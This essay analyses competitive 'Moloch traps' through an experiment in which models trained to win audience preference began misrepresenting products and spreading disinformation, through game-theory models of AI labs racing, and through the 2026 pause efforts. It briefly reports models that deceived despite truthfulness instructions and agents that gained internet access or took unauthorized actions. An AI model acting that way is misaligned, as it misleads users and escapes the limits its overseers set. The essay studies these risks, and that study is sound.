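| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
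| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. With those included, problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

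The percentages in the abstract sound more dramatic than this. A commenter on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of its 188.6% increase in disinformation, though the figure does describe a real change, from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. The claim about sales is much weaker. The abstract puts a 6.3% gain in sales next to a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14% amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training.

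The simulated audience is a bigger limitation, because it only reads two texts and chooses one. Real customers can discover that the case isn't silicone, send it back and warn other buyers, which punishes a dishonest seller. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. That shows the pitches appeal to people, but not that the lies would keep working on real customers, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize made-up claims. The results also changed when they described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

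So the experiment moderately supports one step of Boeree's argument, that rewarding whatever wins attention can also reward deception. It doesn't reproduce a whole trap, because it doesn't show that the sellers would be better off if they all stayed honest. El and Zou also encountered an example of the institutions that Moloch's critics have in mind. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job. They found no similar block on training for sales or social media.

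### A check for real traps

Boeree's definition is more useful as a way of sorting problems than as an explanation for all of them. It suggests three questions:

- Would each player prefer that everyone refrain, compared with everyone doing it?
- Does each player gain by doing it anyway?
- Would a binding agreement among the players fix the harm?

The fish farm example passes the test. With ten farms and the numbers above, each farmer loses $30,000 a year if everyone runs a filter and $100,000 if nobody does, yet each still gains $20,000 by switching off her own filter. An agreement with surprise inspections and a fine of more than $20,000 would keep the lake clean.

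The third question has to cover harm to outsiders as well as to the players. Two shops in a price war would both like it to end, though each gains by undercutting the other. But an agreement to keep prices high would hurt their customers, which is why price-fixing is illegal.

Slavery fails the check, although Boeree offered its abolition as a possible example of escape from a trap. Most slaveholders were profiting and didn't want everyone to stop, so they weren't going to end slavery by agreement. The people they harmed weren't players with a choice to make. Slavery does resemble a trap from the side of a single planter, who would have lost money to his rivals if he had freed the people he enslaved and they hadn't.

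## Whether AI companies are trapped and can get out

Boeree claims that competition traps AI companies into rushing, and that their leaders are best placed to change this. Critics dispute both claims. Whether a company is trapped depends partly on what it thinks it would lose in a disaster.

### Two labs and a disaster

Two labs are racing to build AGI, and each can be careful or hasty. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one is hasty, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which nobody wins, and otherwise the hasty lab has a 90% chance of winning. If both are hasty, the chance of disaster is 30%, and otherwise each again has an even chance of winning.

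A disaster also costs each lab an amount *D*. A lone hasty lab then expects 72 − 0.2*D* and its careful rival expects 8 − 0.2*D*. If both are hasty, each expects 35 − 0.3*D*. Here are the results for three values of *D*:

| | *D* = 50 | *D* = 200 | *D* = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each lab, if both are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A hasty lab with a careful rival | 62 | 32 | 12 |
| A careful lab with a hasty rival | −2 | −32 | −52 |
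| Each lab, if both are hasty | 20 | −25 | −55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *D* is below 110. For example, when *D* is 50, both labs rush and end up with 20 instead of 50.

Between 110 and 270, the game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other player defects. At 200, a lab should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 28% likely to be careful too. Above 270, being careful is always better, so there is no trap.

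So two labs with the same technology and the same rival can be in different games because they disagree about the danger. The less worried lab can also lead the more worried one to rush. Suppose one lab thinks *D* is 50 and the other thinks it is 200. The first will rush regardless, and the second, knowing this, will rush too, since it prefers −25 to −32.

*D* also includes only the lab's own losses. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so it may rush even when the harm to the public would be far greater.

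### Whether it has to be a race

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people are too quick to assume that rushing is worthwhile. In a 2023 TIME article, she pointed out that an AI race, unlike an ordinary arms race, may end with the AI winning instead of any of the competitors. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully, although everyone could get there by walking.

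*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes how people behave from what the situation rewards. Chess champions may be playing their hardest at chess, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament. Likewise, cities may be hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and giving up on coordinating with rivals they assume will never stop.

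In the two-lab example, Grace is in effect arguing that *D* may be above 270. That would make rushing a mistake, but it wouldn't stop anyone who thinks *D* is 50. Her argument is therefore a reason to persuade AI leaders of the danger, which is a different task from building trust among leaders who already accept it.

The word "race" also suggests a finish line. According to an article in Lawfare, this framing turns every policy choice into a zero-sum sprint and treats the marginal benefits of American superiority in AI as absolute necessities. In the example, a lab's incentive to rush depends heavily on the size of the prize for coming first. If the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40, a lab with a careful rival has no reason to rush even when *D* is zero. It would expect 46.4 from rushing and 50 from taking care, because rushing risks a disaster that would destroy both prizes.

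Hostility between labs has the opposite effect. Suppose the prize is 100 again, but each lab now counts a rival's victory as a loss of 100, perhaps because it thinks the rival would misuse the technology. Rushing is then the better choice, whatever the other lab does, until *D* reaches 320. Labs that would always have been careful when *D* was 300 are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model in which teams can skimp on safety to get ahead. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger.

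"Racing to the Precipice" also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to overtake. Boeree thinks poor information makes traps worse, but her example was a runner who didn't know whether her rivals were cheating. Both can be right, because knowing how careful their rivals are probably helps AI companies, while knowing exactly who is ahead and by how much may hurt.

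### The cost of refusing to race

The alignment researcher who commented on Boeree's forum post objected to her call for selfless AI leaders. A leader who refused to race could lose the job, the researcher argued, so being willing to refuse might not help at all. The researcher thought the key was the penalty for refusing, and wanted to change the conditions so that companies *can* compete on safety, instead of telling them that they should.

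A board's formal power to intervene in an AI company may have little effect in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and rehired him within the week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candor, not of moving too fast, so this doesn't directly test whether a board can slow a company down. But a board that wanted to do so would face the same kind of pressure from employees and investors.

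The two pledges Boeree praised in 2023 didn't last. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. In May 2024 both team leaders left and the company dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

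Anthropic made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training if its models reached certain capabilities before it could be sure they were safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a more flexible policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

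That is close to Boeree's own account of why a careful company would rush, and it came from a company she had held up as a good example. But a company that just wanted to keep going would say the same thing.

There is some evidence that being careful can benefit an AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits join because of one of the company's responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Amodei (2026) called this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Boeree's proposal depends on this mechanism.

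Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals into two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. The first race doesn't make up for the second if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the safest company isn't nearly safe enough.

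### What the treaties show

Boeree's best evidence that people can escape global traps is the treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and Antarctica. Each succeeded under conditions that only partly hold for AI.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most complete success. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. But industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, so people could still have refrigerators. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. An agreement on AI would lack two of these advantages, because no known substitute offers everything powerful AI does without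 the danger, and atmospheric measurements can't reveal a training run.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since the rivals feared each other and were competing for power. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and about 12,200 at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the big cuts came after four decades of building, and they left the United States and Russia able to destroy each other. A government with thousands of warheads gives up little by scrapping one, whereas an AI company that holds back its best model may lose customers. The cuts also aren't secure, since New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, ran only until February 2026.

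Twelve countries originally signed the Antarctic Treaty, and it now has more than fifty members. A later agreement banned mining. Nobody was making large profits in Antarctica, so the signatories were mostly giving up things they might have wanted later. This suggests it is easiest to agree before a prize becomes valuable, and for AI that time has probably passed.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

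In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that had 1,386 signatures by September. It warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that each was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask for the slowdown itself.

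John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge does little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab rushes even if it is sure its rival will be careful, but it can be decisive in a stag hunt, where each lab will be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be too.

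OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and from September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet security targets before returning to product work.

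These pauses count against the idea that no company can ever stop alone. Anthropic did so six months after dropping its promise to stop alone. But both companies had just seen their own systems break into places they shouldn't have, which gave them a selfish reason to fix things and, in the terms of the example, may have raised *D*. The pauses also lasted only weeks.

On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) counted Satya Nadella among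 the supporters, three years after Boeree criticized his boast about making Google dance. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dissented.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

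Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time this would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the effect of the six-week delay on dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research carries on. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. These are the results for the waiting periods:

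| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The two sets of estimates agree reasonably well, but they come from one group's model, so they aren't independent. If they are even roughly right, the longer wait is still much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Lifland thinks the world needs many years and that only a deal with China could provide them. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

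The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He also objected that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

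Investors, at least, didn't punish Anthropic for its restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the low cost to investors may also mean that the measure had little effect.

### Stopping alone or bargaining first

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, whose essay gave Moloch traps their name, argued against a strategy known as SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which people who think their company is building something catastrophic quit and tell the world. Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he favors "win-win bargaining". His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

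The dispute is mainly about Alexander's fallback, Plan C, in which the more careful companies would build the largest lead they can, then use it to make their AI safe before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing because you believe you are the good guys. He sees it as a betrayal of Alexander's older principle of using only methods that would make the world better if everyone used them.

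In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends an option in between, in which one lab stops capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. This limits its losses. In the two-lab example, this could work at *D* = 200, where the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too, but not at *D* = 50, where the rival would use the time to get ahead. In June, Anthropic had expected the second result. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

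### Rules for everyone

The companies may be rushing because they expect enormous benefits and think the risk is acceptable. If so, they aren't trapped and just disagree with their critics about the facts. Their lobbying is some evidence of which explanation is right. A trapped company would ask for limits on everybody and keep racing until it got them, whereas a company happy with the pace would have no reason to ask.

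In 2026 several companies did ask for joint restraint. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Because the limits would be shared, the proposal is little evidence of what OpenAI would do alone.

The support for Boeree's view would be stronger if the companies had nothing else to gain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of the rules but the many businesses making small custom models can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political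 scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that the race is harmful, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and doubted that the industry should police itself.

Sacks's objection is strongest against audits and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is weaker against the waiting period, which applies to new frontier models and would give followers time to catch up. A law could also exempt small developers, though safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those anyone can download and modify.

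Even if the companies mean what they say, they can't pass the law themselves. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

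Boeree doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the pacing proposals. By the end of 2026, several of the leaders she had appealed to were asking governments to change the rules for them.
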